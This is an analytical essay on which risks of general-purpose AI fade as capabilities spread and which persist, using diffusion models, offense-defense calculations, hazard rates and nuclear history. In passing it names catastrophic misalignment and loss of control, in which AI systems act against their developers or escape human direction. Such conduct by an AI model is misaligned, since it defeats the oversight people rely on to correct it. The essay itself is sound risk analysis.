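# Which risks of general-purpose AI fade as the technology spreads, and which remain

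## What makes a risk transient or durable

General-purpose AI means AI models that can do many kinds of tasks, including tasks nobody specifically trained them to do. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are familiar examples. Researchers and governments associate many dangers with these models. A model might help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, or help a novice make a pathogen. The few companies and states that own the best models might gain too much power over everyone else. A model might also act against its developers' intentions.

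How long a risk lasts is separate from how severe it is. A transient risk would shrink greatly once many actors have the capability behind it, knowledge has grown, and institutions have had time to adapt. A durable risk would remain after those changes, because it comes from lasting properties of the technology or of the world it acts on.

A thought experiment separates transient risks from durable ones. In this scenario, every actor has the same AI capability, so nobody is ahead. Regulators, companies and ordinary users have had the years they need to adjust, and better models have replaced today's, eliminating the faults of immature engineering. A danger that exists today is durable if it would remain under these conditions.

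A single use of AI can carry both a transient risk and a durable one. Phishing, the practice of tricking people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, is an example. A language model can write convincing phishing messages cheaply. Part of the danger is that staff and mail filters have learned to catch cruder messages than these, and much of that part would fade as they adapt. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that when a model is asked to write a persuasive email, whether the email is for marketing or fraud cannot be determined from the request. This part of the risk is durable because a better model would still lack that information, which only the sender has.

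A transient risk can still be grave. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn that some harms are path-dependent, meaning that a process left unchecked for a short time may do permanent damage. Their example is a major labor market disruption, which could lead to social instability that is harder to repair than the early job losses would have been.

### Why risks fade or grow

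Some risks fade because others catch up with whoever had a capability first. If only one company can find flaws in everybody's software, much of the danger to others comes from that imbalance, and it lessens when they can examine their own systems equally well.

Other risks fade because people learn more. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The asteroid was either on a collision course or not, so the 2% reflected only gaps in astronomers' knowledge, and further measurement settled the matter. An estimate of 10% for nuclear war within a decade mostly reflects a future that is still undetermined, and more observation is unlikely to settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor place catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intent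 with disastrous results, among the risks that research might show to be zero. Research might also show that the danger is real, so nobody can know beforehand whether a risk that rests on ignorance will prove transient.

Institutions can also catch up. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* recounts that road deaths rose with the number of motor vehicles for much of the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing. Manufacturers added seatbelts, crumple zones and airbags, governments enforced speed limits, and norms about drink-driving changed. People still die on the roads, so this too was a mixed case, and the improvement took decades of deliberate work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the similar histories of aviation, medicine and nuclear energy show that improvement is possible, but not that safeguards will be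 adequate in a particular case. Institutions can improve every year and still fall behind if the capability they have to control grows faster.

Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holders to many others, can also increase a risk. Suppose each holder independently has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster with the capability. With n holders, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n, which is about 1% for ten holders and about 63% for a thousand. These numbers are illustrative, and real holders are neither equal nor independent. But more holders still mean more risk wherever one misuse is enough to cause a disaster and having the capability doesn't protect the victims. Equal access would worsen this risk even though it would remove the danger of a monopoly. Whether the increased risk lasts depends on whether defenses eventually arrive.

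### How a capability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of the process. It concerns compute, the computing resources that developers use to train a model. An investment of i dollars buys a number of computing operations b, which depends on hardware prices: b = f_h(i). Training methods turn those operations into performance p: p = f_a(b). Together,

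p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f(i).

Hardware and methods both improve, so f rises over time, and the same investment yields more performance next year than this year.

A rising f has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance over time, for the richest developers as well as the poorest.

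The standard example of the access effect, now several years old, is the cost of training a program to classify images in ImageNet, a well-known test collection. Reaching 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Prices for using language models have since fallen even faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance was dropping by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. Pilz and colleagues model the cost of training a model rather than running one, but a fall in either widens access.

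Suppose a model gains some ability X once its performance passes a threshold. At first, nobody can afford to train such a model. The largest investor is the first who can, followed by a mid-sized company and eventually an individual. By then, the largest investor's models are far past the threshold. Dangerous abilities should likewise appear first in the models of a few rich developers and later spread to many actors.

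The gap between leaders and followers therefore closes for any fixed ability but need not close at the frontier (the most capable models at a given time), so capabilities may never be equal outside the thought experiment. However, Pilz and colleagues describe conditions under which followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which a better program was hardly more useful, so a leader in such a field loses its advantage. In financial trading, by contrast, a tiny lead can bring large rewards because all the value lies in beating a competitor. Where being ahead matters in this way, a danger that comes from somebody's lead could persist as long as the lead does.

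The basic model assumes constant investment, equal access to better methods, and actors who use only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions is quite true, and Pilz and colleagues relax each in turn. Leading developers have raised their spending much faster than others and keep some methods secret, which widens their lead. The lead narrows immediately when a model's parameters are stolen or published. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, without paying to train it.

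### Frontier targets, fixed targets and the adaptation buffer

The access effect matters most for policy when the danger lies in one particular ability. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to monitor the most advanced models has a frontier target. It can concentrate on the few organizations with enormous computing clusters, because building the most advanced model takes more and more resources. Stopping terrorists from getting AI help with an attack on the power grid is a fixed-capability target. The ability to give that help may be extremely expensive when it first appears, but the cost of reproducing it falls every year.

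Toner is answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing model parameters and building in safeguards. She shares their concern about catastrophic misuse but rejects trying to prevent the spread indefinitely. She compares this to controlling uranium in a world where the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking. The controls would grow more invasive and less effective. Inspectors could at first watch the large enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

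Toner's proposal starts from the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. She calls this period an adaptation buffer, because people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They might stockpile protective equipment against an outbreak, or help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can postpone wide availability by keeping new models private for months or years. Better forecasts, including trials that measure how much a model helps a novice, let preparation start sooner.

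The buffer can be short. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Toner acknowledges limits to her argument. She would not like humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, amid economic and geopolitical turmoil. A new technique might also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. She also excludes loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. She is much less confident that adaptation would work there, because people have long experience of powerful tools in bad hands but none of machines more capable than themselves.

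### Where adaptation can act

To work out what people could usefully do with the time, Bernardi and colleagues trace the chain of events that leads to harm. Somebody develops a capability, it diffuses, and somebody uses it in a way that could do damage. That use causes an initial harm, which then has a wider impact. In their example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing messages (phishing tailored to particular people). The initial harm is a break-in at an arms manufacturer. The wider impact comes when the criminal sells the stolen files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it.

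Developers and regulators can intervene at development and diffusion, for example by training a model to refuse certain requests or by limiting who may use it. Bernardi and colleagues reserve the word adaptation for measures further along the chain, which take the capability and its diffusion as given:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can hide its employees' contact details, and the state can punish offenders.
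- Defense lowers the chance that the use succeeds. Staff can learn to recognize the messages, and the company can restrict sensitive files to very few people.
- Remedy reduces the damage after a success. The company can plant false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust what it has bought.

Because these measures act at different points, the failure of one does not by itself make a risk durable. For example, Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Defense, as Bernardi and colleagues define it, would then be poor, but avoidance might still work through controls on laboratory equipment and screening of synthetic DNA orders. Loss of control looks harder to address because one remedy Bernardi and colleagues list, removing harmful AI decision-makers from their posts, works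 only if people still have the power to remove them.

Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to carry out such measures resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build it as "uneven and largely untested". The speed of adaptation is a further difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that general-purpose technologies take decades to change an economy. Electric dynamos, for example, brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and their work around them. This is a reason to expect gradual disruption from AI, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker may only need to download a model, while a hospital has to change its routines before it is safer.

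*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about the chance of catastrophic outcomes from 24 risks, both under business as usual and with pragmatic mitigation. Mitigation lowered the expected severity of every risk. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell by nine percentage points to 12%, and the one for misalignment fell by eight points to 9%. The estimate for centralization of power was still 11% with mitigation, and one expert called it perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk, since those who develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The experts were judging realistic measures, not the effect of unlimited time, so their estimates cannot show which risks would last forever, but they suggest that experts expect substantial risk to remain after such measures.

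### What a wrong classification costs

If a government mistakes a transient risk for a durable one, it will build permanent controls against a danger that would have faded, and those controls have drawbacks. For example, limiting what a model knows about viruses also hinders students and medical researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies concentrates the market and leaves many products dependent on the same model, so that one flaw exposes all of them. Halting development is not necessarily safe either. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) shows that if a risky technology already exists, further development can lower the total risk, by bringing technical solutions sooner or by making society rich enough to spend more on safety.

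The opposite mistake is to wait for a lasting danger to pass. Defenses that need permanent funding get a temporary budget, and developers release models on the assumption that society will cope. Some of these decisions are irreversible, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can never recall an open model, though it can always open a closed one later. This is a good argument for delaying release when there is real doubt about a dangerous ability. It is a much weaker argument for permanent restriction, because the access effect continues during the delay and other developers will reach the same ability.

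In Tse and colleagues' framework, the same model can be too dangerous to release in one year and acceptable in another, depending on how much harm the society receiving it can absorb at the time. Delaying release therefore helps only if someone uses the time to build defenses.

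## Tests for telling the two apart

Nobody can test what would happen if every actor had the same AI and had had years to adjust, so people have to judge a risk from what they can observe now. Four questions help: what limits the harm today, who gains when attackers and defenders have equally good tools, whether the source of the harm runs out, and how the danger adds up over the years. Each question comes with a small calculation that leaves something out.

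### What holds the harm down

A bottleneck is the scarce thing (a material, a skill, money or a secret) that keeps most people from causing a given harm. The test is to name the bottleneck and ask whether the spread of AI will make it less scarce. Many harms require a series of steps. If an attempt gets through them with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ, its overall chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

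Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Suppose, using invented figures, that a would-be criminal has a 5% chance of getting into a company's network, then a 50% chance of reaching the important files unnoticed, and then a 20% chance of collecting the money and escaping arrest. The overall chance of success is 0.5%. An AI tool that made the break-in certain would raise it twentyfold, to 10%, whereas a tool that perfected the second step would only double it, to 1%. If people pass a step with probability p, a tool that helps with that step can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p, so help with an easy step adds little, however good the tool is.

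The remaining obstacles then limit the harm. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives a possible example. Anyone launching many attacks needs to send them from many separate places on the internet, because defenders block the sources they recognize. If AI speeds up everything except building and maintaining that infrastructure, the infrastructure becomes the new bottleneck.

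If a harm is limited mainly by people's lack of knowledge or routine skill, it will probably grow as AI spreads, and then only better defenses can reduce it again. If the main obstacle is something AI does not supply, the spread of AI may make little difference.

But it's hard to tell which scarcity matters. Attacks may be rare because people lack the skill or material, or because few people want to carry them out. The formula also treats the steps as separate, although one model may help with all of them. In the ransomware example, a tool that only doubled the chance of success at each step would raise the overall chance eightfold. Attackers can sometimes get around a bottleneck, for instance by buying what they cannot make, so a reassuring answer needs checking again whenever a substitute appears.

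### Equal tools for attackers and defenders

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending, for a given kind of attack and a given level of investment by each side. Scholars of international relations developed the idea for armies. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) also apply it to cyberattacks and ask how the balance changes when both sides invest more. The spread of AI raises much the same question, because an AI tool that finds software flaws faster works like extra investment by everyone who has it.

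They start from a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Earlier writers had often described the balance with a single ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, for example, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that this implies $6 million would be just enough against $2 million, which need not be true. A wall along half a border achieves little because invaders go around it, while a wall twice as long may close the border altogether. They therefore use two measures, both of which can change as the defender invests more:

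- Ratio-for-success is D divided by the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*, where S* is a chosen level of success. A higher value means an easier attack.
- Success-from-a-ratio is F(D/R*, D), the success an attacker can expect when the defender invests R* times as much as the attacker. Setting R* to 1 gives the case of equal investment.

Their cyberattack model concerns zero days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A system contains N flaws, and nobody adds new ones. Each unit of effort uncovers one flaw on average until none are left, and what one side finds has no bearing on what the other finds. The attacker can then expect this many zero days:

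F(A, D) = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

With ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days when each side puts in one unit of effort, 2.5 when each puts in five, 0.9 again at nine, and none at ten. The ratio-for-success follows the same pattern. To expect one zero day, the attacker needs two units of effort if the defender puts in five, but ten if the defender puts in nine. If the defender puts in more than nine, no amount of effort is enough for the attacker.

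Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low investment, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort by both gives the attacker more gaps to exploit. At high investment, the defender has found nearly every flaw and already knows about the ones the attacker discovers. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this condition defensive saturation.

A simplified version turns the expected number of zero days into a probability. Suppose that there are ten flaws and that each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker finds a particular flaw that the defender misses with probability p(1 − p), so the chance that the attacker holds at least one is

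1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

The expected number is 10p(1 − p), the same as in the original model when both sides spend 10p units of effort. The simplified version is also easy to adjust for defenders who don't patch every flaw they know about. In the last column below, the defender patches only 80% of the flaws it finds.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker holds a usable flaw if the defender patches all it finds | Attacker holds a usable flaw if the defender patches 80% |
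|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

Incomplete patching hardly matters when both sides have weak tools, because the defender misses most flaws anyway, but it removes nearly all the benefit of saturation when both have excellent tools. Better AI can therefore make software much safer in the long run, but only for organizations that can repair flaws about as fast as they find them.

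*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) supports this with a model in which an attacker decides how hard to search for flaws after seeing the defender's investment. The attacker stops searching once m × μ ≥ θ, where m is the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and μ is the rate of repair. The threshold θ rises when a successful attack is worth more or the attacker searches more productively, and falls when attacking costs more. A defender who repairs twice as fast can deter the same attacker with half the rate of discovery. But if AI doubles the attacker's search productivity, the defender has to double m × μ to keep the attacker away.

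Not every conflict turns in the defender's favor at high investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- Full coverage of any one point stops an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

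Missile defense probably fails the second of these, since interceptors sometimes miss and interfere with each other when there are too many. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target and the defender fires one per missile, an average of two missiles get through when the attacker fires ten, and twenty get through when it fires a hundred. Growth on both sides always helps the attacker in this case, so a risk with this structure would be durable even if both sides had equal means.

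The best way to check such reasoning is to give attackers and defenders the same AI and compare their results. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) did this in contests where some AI agents tried to break into systems that others protected. When a defense counted as successful only if it also kept the service running, there was no statistically significant difference between the defenders' success rate and the attackers' rate of initial access. This is evidence against the claim that attackers always win under equal access, but it does not show that the two sides are equal. The main weakness of the equal-access test is that real defenders may be slower to act. The contests started both sides at the same moment under the same conditions, but a hospital with the same model as its attacker may still wait weeks for permission to restart a server.

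Garfinkel and Dafoe's model makes other simplifications, not all of which favor the defender. It assumes that the two sides search for flaws independently, but if both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which leaves fewer zero days. The assumption that nobody adds new flaws matters more.

### Whether the balance changes at all

One objection to worrying about the offense-defense balance is historical. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable increase in biological attacks. Between 1400 and 2013, deaths in war per head of population varied enormously from year to year but showed almost no long-run trend, despite every major technological revolution in that period. On this view,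 anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has to explain why it should differ from earlier technologies. One suggested reason for the stability is that every attacker is also a defender. Hackers have to protect their own computers and invaders have to hold the territory they conquer, so a technology that makes attack or defense easier doesn't clearly favor either side.

This is a reasonable starting point, but the evidence suffers from survivorship bias. If an earlier shift had destroyed civilization, nobody would be here to compile the record, so the record can only contain shifts that civilization survived. War deaths are also a poor measure of the balance between attack and defense. The First World War is known for favoring defenders, yet it was one of the deadliest wars in the record, perhaps because casualties depend more on how much loss a nation will accept before it stops fighting.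 Similarly, people put valuable things online only to the extent that they can protect them, so modest losses to hackers may reflect caution as much as a stable balance.

A long-run average also hides brief but extreme harms. If pandemic deaths rose ten-thousandfold for a few years before defenses caught up, the balance would eventually return to normal, but a large part of humanity might be dead. The historical argument, if correct, is a reason to think that many risks are transient, but it doesn't show that they are small.

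Another criticism is that strategy and politics matter more than technology. An offense-defense balance exists only for particular opponents with particular aims, and a defensive measure in one conflict can encourage attack in another. For example, a country that protects its own people against a pathogen has less reason to fear that the disease will spread back to them if it uses the pathogen as a weapon. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that a tendency toward offense or defense is not intrinsic to AI, but depends on who has access, how models spread, what safeguards exist and the surrounding society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says the cyber balance depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. An equal-access calculation is therefore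 valid only for a stated conflict under stated policies, and the same capability may pose a temporary risk in one country and a lasting one in another.

Lohn's 2025 review found no single answer even within cybersecurity. Lohn collected nine arguments that the field favors offense and nine that it favors defense, added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, and considered how AI would change each. For example, an attacker needs only one success and can choose when to strike, while a defender designs the network and can watch everything that happens on it. Lohn listed 44 expected effects of AI, of which some help attackers and others help defenders. AI will write more code for defenders to protect, but it can also rewrite insecure code. Replacing employees with AI agents removes people who fall for tricks, but attackers can manipulate the agents digitally. Lohn calls the individual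 assessments preliminary, but they are a good reason to apply the tests to one type of attack at a time.

Forecasts of the balance between offense and defense have often been wrong, too. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to recognize how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted it toward defense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the effects of increasing an existing force, such as the number of flaws that tools can find, are more regular and easier to foresee than those of introducing a new form of force. A new form requires new tactics, which both sides discover partly by trial and error.

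Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, examines an increase of this second type. Today's automated attacks mostly repeat one technique, so a defense that stops the first attempt usually stops the rest. AI agents might instead vary each attempt. If a target has n defenses in a row, each of which fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is

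1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

With ten defenses that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of causing a breach. A million times as many attempts would overwhelm those ten defenses, but adding about 16 equally weak ones would bring the chance back to 0.1%, because each multiplies the number of attempts needed by about 2.3. Modest additions to defense can therefore offset exponential growth in attacks.

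Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a defense they beat stays beaten until the defender notices them. In one example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defenses that take about 20 attempts each to break, and each attempt has a 5% risk of detection. The chance that any attacker gets through all 15 undetected is below 5%. Doubling the detection rate would cut that chance to about one in a hundred million.

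These results are encouraging, but they depend on the defenses failing independently. If there is a 1% chance that all the defenses share a flaw that lets attackers through, adding more of them can never bring the risk below 1%. Defenses may share flaws because many organizations buy their software from the same few suppliers. Extra defenses also cost money and slow down legitimate work, and a small company may not have ten. Where defenses are meant only to delay intruders until somebody notices them, a defender who becomes half as fast relative to the attacker needs about twice as many defenses to keep an intruder's chance of success the same.

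### Stock or flow

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender eventually wins because the number of flaws is fixed, but programmers keep adding flaws to real software. A third test is therefore whether a harm depends on a finite supply, which use or repair will exhaust, or on one that is constantly renewed.

Let V be the number of open flaws, λ the number of new ones per year, and μ the share of open flaws that defenders remove each year. Then

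change in V per year = λ − μV,

and V settles at λ/μ. Suppose that a system starts with 1,000 flaws and defenders remove 10% of the remainder each year. If nobody adds any, about 350 remain after ten years and about 120 after twenty. If programmers add 50 a year, the number also falls at first, but it never drops below 500. The first few years look much the same in both cases, so an early decline is not proof that a risk is transient.

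AI can change both λ and μ. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats flaws as customers that leave a queue when a defender removes them or an attacker exploits them. In one comparison, AI quadruples the arrival rate of flaws and the resources of both attackers and defenders, and the long-run distribution of open flaws stays the same. If AI speeds up attackers and the arrival of flaws but defenders' resources don't change, successful exploits rise disproportionately.

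However, harm can grow even when the number of open flaws stays the same. If four times as many flaws appear and are fixed each year, and attackers exploit the same share of them, four times as many attacks succeed. Flaws may also become more dangerous the longer they stay open. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws that draw in attackers, who attract others, so that doubling the time a flaw stays open can more than double the harm. When harm comes from a flow of new flaws, the number of successful attacks per year is a better measure of progress than the number of open flaws.

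The test also works outside software. The supply of people whom phishing can deceive is renewable, because new employees who have not learned what to look for arrive every year. Training reduces the number who fall for it at any one time, but it has to continue indefinitely.

This test is weak because its answer depends on where one draws the boundary and how long one waits. The flaws in one version of a program are a stock, but new code keeps adding flaws, so the flaws in all software are a flow. A stock may also last for decades, so anyone planning a budget can treat it as a flow. And people can slow a flow at its source, for example by writing programs in languages that rule out certain mistakes. Researchers have tried to measure whether the supply of software flaws runs out, and their evidence needs separate discussion.

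### How the danger adds up

The last test looks at the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a harm happens, given that it has not happened yet. If δ(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the chance of getting to time T without the harm is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ δ(t) dt).

The chance that a harm ever happens depends on the integral of its hazard rate over time, so a small hazard that lasts can carry more total risk than a large one that fades. If a hazard starts at 2% a year and halves every two years, its integral is about 0.058, which gives about a 5.6% chance that the harm ever happens. A constant hazard of 0.2% a year starts out ten times smaller, but over a century it gives a chance of about 18%. The constant hazard becomes the larger of the two after just under seven years, and its cumulative risk catches up after about 29 years.

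The constant hazard deserves steady funding, because most of its danger will come after it stops seeming new. A society that looks only at this year's danger would put all its effort into the fading hazard. That might be right for a year or two, if something can be done quickly.

A falling hazard doesn't always add up to a limited risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who apply the formula to existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss), point out that long-term survival is possible only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite. The area is finite if the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², but not if it falls in proportion to 1/t. Over a human lifetime this distinction may hardly matter, because the risk then depends on how large the hazard is and how quickly it drops.

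Whether a hazard lasts depends partly on what produces it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces a distinction between two kinds of risk to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, so it accumulates with time. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and it does not generally grow if the move takes longer. Bostrom treats AI mainly as a step risk. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, he thinks the risk of remaining in the world before advanced AI is low compared with the risk of the step itself. This is a large part of why he considers fast progress in computer hardware undesirable.

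Trammell and Aschenbrenner model state risk as depending on the level of technology and transition risk as depending on how fast that level rises. If the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ, doubling the speed halves the time spent at each stage but multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ, so the total risk of the stage changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). A pure state risk has ζ = 0, so doubling the speed halves the total. At ζ = 1, speed makes no difference, as when each new invention carries a one-time risk that doesn't depend on how fast it arrives. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total. This calculation assumes that safety policy doesn't change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster progress can be safer in more cases if a government responds sensibly to the danger.

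Despite their names, state risks can be temporary and transition risks can persist. When criminals have a new hacking tool and their victims have no defense, the danger is a state risk, but it ends when the defense arrives. A society that never stops introducing new technologies faces transition risk indefinitely.

The weak point of the hazard test is that nobody can observe the future hazard. The result in the first example depends almost entirely on the assumption that the hazard halves every two years. If it halved every twenty years instead, the total risk would be about 44%, well above that of the constant hazard over a century. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that writers who believe humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils" have mostly asserted that the danger will fall, without defending the claim. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the claim has lacked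 a strong defense and offer one. They argue that as people grow richer, further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety, and the hazard can rise and later fall. Their argument, which assumes that governments choose policy well, gives a reason why a decline is possible. Anyone who calls a particular risk transient still has to say what will bring the hazard down and how soon.

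### Transient risks in succession

Even if every single danger fades, the danger overall may not. Defenders have the diffusion lag, Toner's adaptation buffer, in which to prepare. If they need longer, there is an exposure window, a period when the capability is widely available and the defenses are not yet in place. With A now standing for the time that adaptation takes and L for the diffusion lag, the length of the window is

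max(0, A − L).

Suppose that adaptation takes 18 months, the diffusion lag is 6 months, and a new level of capability appears every 8 months. Each level then has an exposure window of 12 months. The first runs from month 6 to month 18, the second from month 14 to month 26, and the third from month 22 to month 34. Each window closes, but the next one opens four months before that, so exposure is continuous from month 6 onward. On average, 1.5 windows are open at once.

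Under the hazard formula, if each open window carried a 1% yearly chance of some disaster, the average hazard would be 1.5% a year for as long as new levels kept coming, or about a 14% chance over a decade. Each level on its own would carry only about a 1% risk. Someone who examined the levels one by one would correctly call each risk transient but miss the lasting risk created by the continued arrival of new levels.

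Safe periods return only if A − L is shorter than the interval between levels, which is 8 months in this example. Cutting adaptation to 12 months would leave 6-month windows with 2 safe months between them. Delaying wide release enough to lengthen the diffusion lag from 6 to 12 months would have the same effect. If new levels instead came every 16 months, there would be 4 safe months between windows even if adaptation got no faster.

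The illustration treats adaptation time, A, as fixed, but in practice it could grow or shrink with each new level. The same security staff have to deal with every level, so work on one may delay work on the next and lengthen A. But many defenses work against more than one level, which could shorten it. A company that has learned to install patches within a day, or that keeps good backups, is already partly prepared for capabilities that do not exist yet.

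## Nuclear weapons: secrets spread, but material stayed scarce

Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, long enough to compare the early fears with what happened. Some of the initial danger came from one country's lead and from secrets that very few people knew, and both disappeared. The weapons' destructive power remained, as did their need for fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium whose atoms split to release the energy.

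The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The only use of nuclear weapons in war, against Hiroshima and Nagasaki, came during this period, when no other country could retaliate with its own. The monopoly also made agreement harder. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organization would control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Their work is one of 43 reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

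The Soviet test ended the danger that one country could use the bomb without fear of retaliation, but it created the risk of a war in which both sides destroy each other, and that risk remains today.

### A bomb design from open sources

By the 1960s, American officials wondered how much protection secrecy still gave. Analysts spoke of the "Nth country", meaning whichever state would get the bomb next. In spring 1964, before China's first test, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California began an experiment to see whether such a country could design a weapon without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, has released what survives of the reports on the experiment.

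Livermore chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers for calculations, but they had to avoid classified material. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that its members' reactions couldn't reveal that they were on the right track. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work, done part-time, took three. It ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test" of the finished design.

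Officials judged the experiment a success. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the report, told Dobson and Selden that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", and Dobson said the explosion would have been on the scale of Hiroshima. Unlike the wartime designers, Dobson and Selden knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published physics and engineering.

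Nobody built the device, and the Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubted the physicists' confidence. Censors have removed most of the critique by reviewers F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain from the original report. Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, but a small state could probably find three people that good.

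Getting the fissile material would have been harder. A cost estimate in the report put the reactor and processing plants at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Producing the material was the program's main expense, and it was still a bottleneck in 1967, when the basic design was no longer much of one.

### Forecasts of twenty-five nuclear powers

Four countries had nuclear weapons in March 1963, when President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970, and that a president in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with the bomb (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel might all acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. He thought many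 more countries might follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five.

Today there are nine nuclear powers (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). Five of them, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, got the bomb after Kennedy spoke. South Africa also built a few weapons but dismantled them. Half of McNamara's eight countries therefore got the bomb at some point, but the wave of other countries he expected to follow never came.

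Kennedy was warning of what would happen without a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial ban that summer, so it is unfair to treat his figure as a failed prediction. It is more useful as a sign of how many states looked technically able to build a bomb. There are at least four explanations for why so few of them did.

#### Controls on material

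Suppliers can refuse to sell enrichment equipment, and inspectors can monitor existing plants. A lack of material was part of Iraq's trouble. By its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, it had not produced enough material for a single bomb.

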